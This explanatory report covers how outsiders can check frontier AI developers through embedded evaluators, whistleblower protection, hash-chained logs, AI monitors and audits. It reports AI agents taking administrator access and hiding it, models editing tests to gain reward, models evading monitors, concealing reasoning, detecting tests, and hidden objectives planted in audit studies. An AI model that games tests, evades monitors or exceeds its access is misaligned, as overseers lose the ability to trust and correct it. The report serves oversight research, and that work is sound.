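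Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it could decide what the public learns from Faculty's evaluation. OpenAI said that it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say if it had made major redactions.

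No law settles the matter yet. President Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it has no details on how to carry this out. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which they ask for minimum conditions for such evaluation, including broad access, protection from retaliation, and evaluators' control over their own findings.

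### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. They differ considerably in purpose and length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and payment | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; paid | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
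| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly its monitoring systems later | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; unpaid, with computing costs covered | A report, which OpenAI can redact, covering released models only |
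| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Paid | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see some material that outsiders rarely get, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

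OpenAI can also limit what evidence appears in Apollo's reports, so readers could be left with conclusions they can't check. In return, Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly.

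Transluce has editorial control of its report and will publish which requests for extra access OpenAI granted or refused. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. California also does not require a transparency report on these models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in one of them, the board's committee would hear about it but the public would not.

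Publication terms have nevertheless improved. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post. After the August exercise, METR and Redwood could not mention redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when redactions have weakened their evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and nobody has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

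These limits matter because the logs are incomplete. A training record might show that engineers changed a reward, but not whether they had noticed the cheating and decided to tolerate it, which a chat thread would show. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

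Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company should not have the final say on so much of its own investigation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support the article's main complaint. For example, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. METR's assignment is also narrower than the survey of misbehaviour it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but points out that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

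OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The early signs are discouraging. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, which was the main question. It will be able to tell the public why, but that is much less useful than an answer.

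### Staff who speak out

Employees can reveal what a company left out of its documents, including decisions that nobody wrote down. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" open letter about the obstacles to doing so. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

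The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that employees should use such a channel first, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until one existed, even if this meant revealing some confidential information. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and needed to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors.

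California's act now meets some of these demands. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The danger need not involve anything illegal, which addresses one of the letter's main complaints. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and the developer cannot use a contract to stop them.

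That list omits journalists, independent researchers and the general public. A confidentiality agreement can therefore still prevent an employee from telling METR what they could safely tell the attorney general. The act also protects only some staff, and only when they report on certain subjects. An engineer outside the safety teams who knew that a company's test scores depended on edited tests might have only the ordinary protection for reporting illegal conduct. Even a member of a safety team would have to decide whether the cheating could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe or made a published report unlawful, and might well keep quiet if unsure.

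A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell protected criticism from a breach of confidentiality. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, which the company denied.

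Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The public evidence does not show who is right. California's law might protect Korbak's warnings to his managers if he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic, but it would not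 protect a similar warning to METR.

The three researchers wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. The simplest precaution is to say less, which also makes embedded evaluation less informative.

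Nolan (2026) slightly overstates the case in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by concluding that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and the Philadelphia police published their own account of the false tip. But those incidents reached other organisations' computers. When a model misbehaves entirely inside the company, no outside victim can report it, so the public depends much more on staff and evaluators.

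### Records that show when someone has altered them

Evaluators and employees may have to rely on records that people, and perhaps AI agents, could have changed. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's internal systems, and KJZZ reports that the agents tried to hide what they had done. A tamper-evident log lets others notice when an entry has been altered, though it does not prevent the alteration.

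The usual method is a hash chain, in which a computer calculates each entry's fingerprint, or hash, from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint. Here is a toy version for a log of how many times a model edited its tests each day. The chain starts from a fingerprint of 10. To get each new fingerprint, the computer multiplies the previous one by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits.

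| Day | Edited tests | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 10 × 7 + 3 = 73 | 73 |
| Tuesday | 41 | 73 × 7 + 41 = 552 | 52 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 52 × 7 + 5 = 369 | 69 |

On Wednesday evening, the company gives the final fingerprint, 69, to an outside auditor. A month later, someone embarrassed by Tuesday's figure changes it from 41 to 4. When the auditor asks for the log and repeats the calculation, Tuesday's fingerprint comes out as 15 (73 × 7 + 4 = 515) and Wednesday's as 10 (15 × 7 + 5 = 110). Wednesday's fingerprint no longer matches the 69 the auditor was given, so the log must have changed.

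The auditor has to keep its own copy of the fingerprint. If only the company had kept it, it could have replaced 69 with 10 and shown the auditor a consistent chain. The toy rule is also easy to cheat, because changing Wednesday's entry to 64 would bring the final fingerprint back to 69. Real systems use much longer fingerprints and rules designed to make such a replacement practically impossible to find.

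Suppose the company switched off the log on Tuesday, and nobody recorded the 41 edited tests. Wednesday's fingerprint would be 16 (73 × 7 + 5 = 516), and the company would give that number to the auditor. Every later check would succeed, as it would if someone had originally entered 4 instead of 41 on Tuesday. A hash chain can reveal later changes to the log, but not entries that were false or missing from the start.

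Auditors can make it harder for a company to leave work out of its log. They could require an entry every day, so that a missing day would stand out, although the company could still falsely report that it did no training. They could also compare the log with measurements the company does not control, such as a datacentre's electricity use. If the log shows no training on a day when the chips ran at full power, the company needs to explain why.

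Hash chains would also make redactions easier to trust. A company could withhold a transcript from evaluators but leave its fingerprint in the chain. The fingerprint would prove that the transcript existed and reveal any changes the company made before releasing it later. METR and Redwood had to notice for themselves that transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were missing. With numbered entries in a chain, they could have seen how many were missing, provided that OpenAI's systems had logged them all.

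If two managers agreed in conversation to ignore the edited tests, an electricity meter would not record it, and an evaluator would have to hear about it from someone who was there. Under Apollo's terms, that person's account could be published only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence.

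## Whether observers can understand what they see

Even complete and genuine records are useful only to people who can understand them. Observers may have too much to read, may not know the circumstances in which someone wrote a record, or may lack the training to follow it. Some records also concern things that nobody understands, not even the people who built them. A larger audience can read more and is more likely to include the right specialist, but it can't supply context that only insiders have.

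### Too much to read

Anthropic's September figure of about 30,000 agents gives a sense of the volume. The company did not publish how much they write, so suppose each produces a million tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, averaging about three-quarters of an English word each. Suppose also that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

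30,000 agents × 1,000,000 tokens = 30 billion tokens a day

30 billion tokens × 0.75 = 22.5 billion words a day

250 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 120,000 words per reader a day

22.5 billion ÷ 120,000 = 187,500 readers

About 190,000 people would have to read full time, seven days a week, to keep up with what one company's agents write. If the agents wrote only a tenth as much, it would still take about 19,000 people. Much of the text would be code, which people read more slowly than prose.

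But observers can read a random sample instead of everything. If a model edits its tests in one transcript out of a thousand, a random sample of about 3,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one such transcript. Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. Anthropic knew of four serious incidents after scanning about 481 million transcripts. If all four were in that collection, a random sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

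Readers can also go straight to the most important records. Someone who wants to know how a developer responded to edited tests could start with changes to the reward code and skip most of the transcripts. But they would first have to know which of the company's files contain that code.

### Letting AI do the reading

If a language model cost 10 cents per million tokens, it could read the day's 30 billion tokens for $3,000. In 2025, METR used a language model to review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released it. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. But METR still had to trust OpenAI, because it also relied on the company's answers to a checklist to be more confident that the results weren't misleading.

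False alarms would still leave people with a lot to read. Suppose the day's text is 3 million transcripts, and 30 of them contain serious misconduct. An AI reader that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other transcripts, would flag 27 real cases and about 3,000 false ones. At the reading speed above, checking them all would take about 190 people. That is probably too many for a volunteer group, though a regulator could hire them.

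The AI reader also has to be capable enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model worked on a task while another reviewed its actions for signs that it was pursuing a different task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so the public may have to check a new agent with an older, weaker reader. Summaries in METR's *Notes* give mixed evidence on how serious this is. In August 2025, METR researchers found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors, but in October they reported that small models can learn to evade larger ones.

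Observers could instead use the developer's own strongest model, but then they would be trusting a model trained by the company they wanted to check. They could test it by planting known examples of misconduct in the records and counting how many it found, or compare its findings with those of a rival company's model. These tests would work best for kinds of misconduct that people had already thought of. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports a similarly limited hope from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He thinks independent monitoring models can help track specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with evaluations, if they improve along with the models they monitor.

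### Missing context

Even the person who sets an AI agent's task may not understand its messages. Willison (2026) quotes a review by Theo Browne, who asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later the agent stopped to ask which of two file names "r24's reviewer" used for its clips. Browne had no idea what this meant. An outsider reading a developer's logs would face the same problem thousands of times, and might not be able to tell whether an entry such as "r24 waived, same as last time" recorded a harmless shortcut or a skipped safety test.

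Public visibility would help with this if it let readers look up what r24 was and what happened last time. Partial disclosure makes the problem worse, as METR's study of AI research at Anthropic illustrates. From August to October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Mowshowitz reports their main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

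Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report's summary. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

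Outsiders used public scores to propose other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, noted that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so perhaps the company was getting the same one-time benefit later, and automated research had little to do with it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and favoured the interpretation that progress jumped when the Mythos models arrived, then accelerated moderately.

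These are competent readings, but the observers who made them could not test them against the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single step and the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, observers could tell a continuing acceleration from a one-time jump only because they had a few data points that companies normally keep secret.

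### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders did better in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a technical record that few members of the public could interpret unaided. It gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that the company had kept out of training.

Raschka (2026) explains the calculation for general readers in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model sees the start of a text, such as "I really like", and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, then averages these values over the whole test. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a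 typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plotted the scores of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.06 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Standard scaling laws, by which each further increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement, would suggest a slowdown.

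The data could not show why loss had started to fall faster. OpenAI mostly credits its investments in research and computing over several years. It thinks automation contributed less, although AI has meaningfully helped design its most recent models. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reached a similar view from public information and criticised METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas and computing power at once. In that case, loss would fall steeply for a while even if AI had contributed nothing.

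Raschka wanted to see the same scores plotted against the computing power used in training. That graph would help show whether OpenAI had improved its methods or mainly trained larger models. If newer models scored higher than the older trend predicted for their computing power, that would suggest better methods. The graph wouldn't show whether people or AI had thought of the improvements, so outsiders would also need records of the research itself.

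Other readers questioned the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. A model that reads longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses, so its average score can get worse even if it understands the text equally well. If this had hidden half of the earlier progress, the true early rate would be 0.044 a year, and loss would now be falling about 3.5 times as fast as it did then, rather than seven times, which would still be a large acceleration.

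### Why easy measures are hard to interpret

OpenAI warned that the loss figures have several weaknesses. Developers test their models on different data, and loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so progress may appear to slow near that limit even as models gain more ability from each small improvement. The figures also leave out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same criticism when he published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December.

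The scores Kaplan compared, as reported by IT之家, show how much this omission matters. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 is much more capable because OpenAI trained it to reason. Someone who judged GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 only by their loss would expect GPT-4.5 to be the best, but it is 12 points behind o3. If a regulator limited only loss, developers could stay within the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning.

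Companies' measures of automated research raise similar problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that observers should care about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave more detailed records than people do and can help check each other's work. It could also widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can review, and leaving fewer researchers who know the systems well enough to notice mistakes.

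The paper proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together, because none is reliable alone. A company might let AI make more high-stakes decisions only because its models had improved, but outsiders would have good reason to worry if reviewers were also finding more defects in the models' work. The easiest metrics to collect, such as the number of researchers and how the company divides its computing power, are mostly about how much it automates. Finding out how many mistakes reviewers miss takes much more effort, because the company would have to recheck finished work.

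OpenAI published a second set of automation figures in November and called the picture "still partial". From March to October, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. The median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at customer prices in October, up 62% from September. That increase might reflect more useful work, or just agents using more tokens on the same task.

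Experts can reach quite different conclusions from such figures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less capable in real research than influential forecasts had predicted, and that the gap is growing. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic point to rapid acceleration. The two views are partly compatible, since models could be improving faster than before and still fall short of a very aggressive forecast. But someone who read only Naam's article would think the problem much less urgent than someone who read only Mowshowitz's.

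Outside analysis can make a headline number more informative. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic reported implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. Surveys don't settle how large the gain is. METR (2026) compares self-reported gains of about fourfold at Anthropic with about twofold in METR's own research, and notes that both sources advise great caution.

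Test scores are also becoming less precise as models improve. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. It was therefore unclear whether the apparent acceleration at the time was real. By November, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Using several measures helps a little. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four public metrics and found none in one of them, possibly because recent training had not focused on the kind of problem it tests.

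### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An expert reader can also find that a company's published evidence does not support its conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Its evidence included a survey of how the company used the model. METR reviewed this part of the report in May.

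METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up research before automating all of it.

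METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It still accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in a company's reasoning. It also shows the limits of reading a published report, because a careful member of the public could have rejected a conclusion that METR thought was correct. METR had seen some unpublished material and could test the model, but most readers could do neither. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer more detailed answer options and report other kinds of evidence, which would let readers judge more for themselves.

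### Systems that their makers don't understand

Engineers can read the code that trains a model, but the finished model is a set of numbers that nobody has fully explained. The model's chain of thought is easier to read because it is ordinary text, but the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning may leave out whatever led to the answer. For example, a model might edit a test to get a higher reward and write only that the test "looks outdated".

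Some of this risk grows as models improve. IT之家 reports that Kaplan acknowledged stronger base models can do more reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. He added that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. METR's *Notes* summarises an experiment in which researchers trained four models on a few examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On different tasks, the models' average success at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it suggests that a little training meant for something else could make a chain of thought less trustworthy.

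Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test.

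Good results are harder to interpret when a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score, on which lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. The larger model may be better behaved, or it may be better at noticing tests, and Kaplan cautions that growing test awareness complicates interpretation. OpenAI expects the main methods of alignment auditing to become less reliable as its models improve. Public records of ordinary work would help because that work isn't staged as a test, but observers would still have to find any misconduct in them.

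Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by examining the network itself. One difficulty is that a single unit of a network often seems to represent many unrelated concepts, as Anthropic's interpretability researchers explain on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They built toy models in which they could fully understand how this happens, but the models that companies release are far larger and more complicated. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda said that his team had moved to testing methods on safety problems in today's models. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests.

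If a leading developer's specialists can't fully explain its models, publishing the models' internal activity would not let the public fully explain them either. Outsiders might invent better tools if they could study that activity, which is one reason to give more of them access.

### Finding a planted objective

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much access auditors need to discover a model's hidden aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models preferred odd things, such as recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed preferences. It began to exploit others too, which suggested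 that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams had three days to find a model's aim, which they had not been told. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model and applying interpretability tools. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

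Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, especially since the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The experiment may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents describing the behaviour the auditors were looking for. In a real case, a model might develop an unwanted aim from millions of small rewards, and no document would describe it.

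*AuditBench*, a larger benchmark from 2026, supports some of this caution. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent exposed behaviours more easily when they came from training on invented documents rather than on examples of the behaviour. It did best with tools that only sent messages to the model, although tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped. Access to weights therefore does not guarantee success, and clever questioning can achieve more than the fourth team's failure suggests.

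Total research transparency would give the public more access than the fourth team had, including access to the training code and paid experiments. The public would still have less access than the other three teams, which could examine the weights and all the training data.

### Many eyes on open-source software

Programmers have long debated whether a large audience finds more mistakes. In the 1990s, Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, which anyone can read and modify, summed up the optimistic view as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

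Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a particular fault, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of a thousand readers notices it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and at least one of 5,000 readers would almost certainly notice it. But people who assume someone else has already checked the code may not look. And if finding a fault requires knowledge that none of the readers has, the probability is zero no matter how many readers there are.

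The Heartbleed bug showed how few people may be checking public code. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A release in March 2012 lacked a check, which let attackers read parts of a server's memory that could include passwords and encryption keys. Anyone could have found the mistake in the public code, but it remained for two years, until security researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered it independently in 2014. OpenSSL had only a handful of developers and very little money, although huge companies depended on it.

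A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a widely used program for compressing files, then in early 2024 added a hidden backdoor that could give an attacker control of many Linux computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not reviewing xz, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release. He had noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to xz.

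Advocates and critics of openness can both cite this case. Freund could trace the problem through the program's code because it was public, and he found the backdoor before it reached most users. But the attacker had put a crucial part of the backdoor only in the packaged releases, so even a careful reader of the public code repository would have missed it. An AI developer could deceive readers in the same way by publishing code that differed slightly from the code it ran.

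In both cases, skilled people found the faults because they had a reason to investigate, and a casual audience would have contributed little. OpenSSL was also much easier to study than a frontier developer's records would be. It had several hundred thousand lines of code, while the imagined company's agents would write billions of words every day.

### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), by the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues more broadly that the ideal of transparency wrongly equates seeing a system with understanding and governing it. Organisations can bury important facts under trivial ones, and even a system's designers may be unable to explain it. Systems also change, so what someone learns from one version may not be true of the next.

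Ananny and Crawford recommended looking inside a system and also across it, at how people, institutions and machines work together. In the case of the edited tests, observers might learn less from the weights than from knowing that managers had promised a release date and that nobody on the team was assigned to read transcripts. This criticism is persuasive against schemes that publish only code and data. It is weaker against proposals that would also open staff discussions to observers, although these would still miss what people say in private.

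Most people arguably don't need to understand the records if a few competent readers do. Patients rely on medical researchers to read drug trials, and most computer users have never heard of xz. METR needed two days to turn OpenAI's loss figures into an estimate that journalists and legislators could use. Other readers then pointed out a possible problem with the tokens and another explanation for the trend, so the public did not have to rely entirely on METR.

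Relying on competent readers works only if they have enough evidence to check each other. Several people could argue about the loss figures because they all had the same numbers, whereas the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic left outsiders arguing mostly about data they could not see. Competent readers also need time and money, which OpenSSL's few developers lacked. And there are no competent readers for things nobody yet knows how to interpret, such as most of a model's internal activity.

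People who can't follow the technical arguments can still judge experts by whether their predictions come true. For example, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities to appear as its models' loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though it does not know what they will be. If it keeps publishing the loss figures, anyone will be able to see whether such capabilities appear in that range.

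## How being watched changes what people do

The deterrence argument assumes that people at a developer will behave better if they expect others to see what they do. A good deal of research supports the general idea. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock cite studies in which people who believed they were being watched worked harder, gave more to charity, followed recycling rules more closely and stole less.

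Nearly everyone agrees about what good conduct is in these cases, but AI research involves many judgement calls, and observers often can't tell which choice is right. A researcher who wants to impress them may do what looks competent, even if something else would work better.

### Watching results and watching decisions

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who wants to appear capable to an employer. Prat shows that letting the employer see the consequences of the expert's decision is beneficial, but that letting the employer also see the decision itself can make the expert ignore useful information.

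The following example adapts Prat's numerical example to an AI laboratory. Suppose a model has a hidden fault and a researcher has time for only one test. The fault is equally likely to be a common one, which only the conventional test finds, or an unusual one, which only an odd-looking new test finds. Half of researchers are skilled. They always recognise the signs of a common fault, but if the fault is unusual, their hunch about which test to run is right only half the time. Unskilled researchers' hunches are right half the time for either kind of fault. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the researchers themselves.

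If managers see only whether the test found the fault, researchers do best by following their hunches. Skilled researchers then succeed 75% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, for an average of 62.5%. After a success, managers raise their estimate of the chance that the researcher is skilled from 50% to 60%, and after a failure they lower it to 33%.

Now suppose managers also see which test the researcher ran. If all researchers still followed their hunches, managers would estimate the chance that a researcher is skilled as follows.

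| Test the researcher ran | The fault was common | The fault was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 67% | 50% |
| Odd-looking | 0% | 50% |

The bottom left figure is zero because a skilled researcher never mistakes a common fault for an unusual one. Running the odd test can therefore ruin a researcher's reputation but can't improve it.

Consider a researcher whose hunch favours the odd test. Such hunches are right two times out of three, so the possible reputations average out like this:

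Odd test: ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 0% ≈ 33%

Conventional test: ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 67% ≈ 56%

The researcher runs the conventional test, even though it will probably miss the fault. Since every researcher in this position does the same, everyone runs the conventional test, and the success rate falls from 62.5% to 50%. Managers also learn nothing about who is skilled, because skilled and unskilled researchers now behave identically.

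The result depends on the numbers. If skilled researchers also recognised unusual faults at least three times out of four, they could safely follow their hunches while being watched, and managers would learn more by watching. The model also assumes that researchers care only about their reputations. Many safety researchers presumably care whether the AI model is dangerous, which would make them more willing to run unusual tests.

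In Prat's model, only the fear of visible failure stops the expert from conforming, so showing decisions is safest when observers can also see the consequences. Prat concludes that employers should not reveal a decision before its consequences are known. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have carried it out. This advice is hard to apply to AI safety, because a poor safety test might have no visible consequences for years, while public logs would show the researcher's choice of test the same day.

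A clear rule mostly removes the problem. Prat cites a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that extra information about a worker never hurts an employer who can tie rewards to what it observes. If a rule bans training runs above a certain size, observers know what compliance looks like, and staff can't impress them by doing something else.

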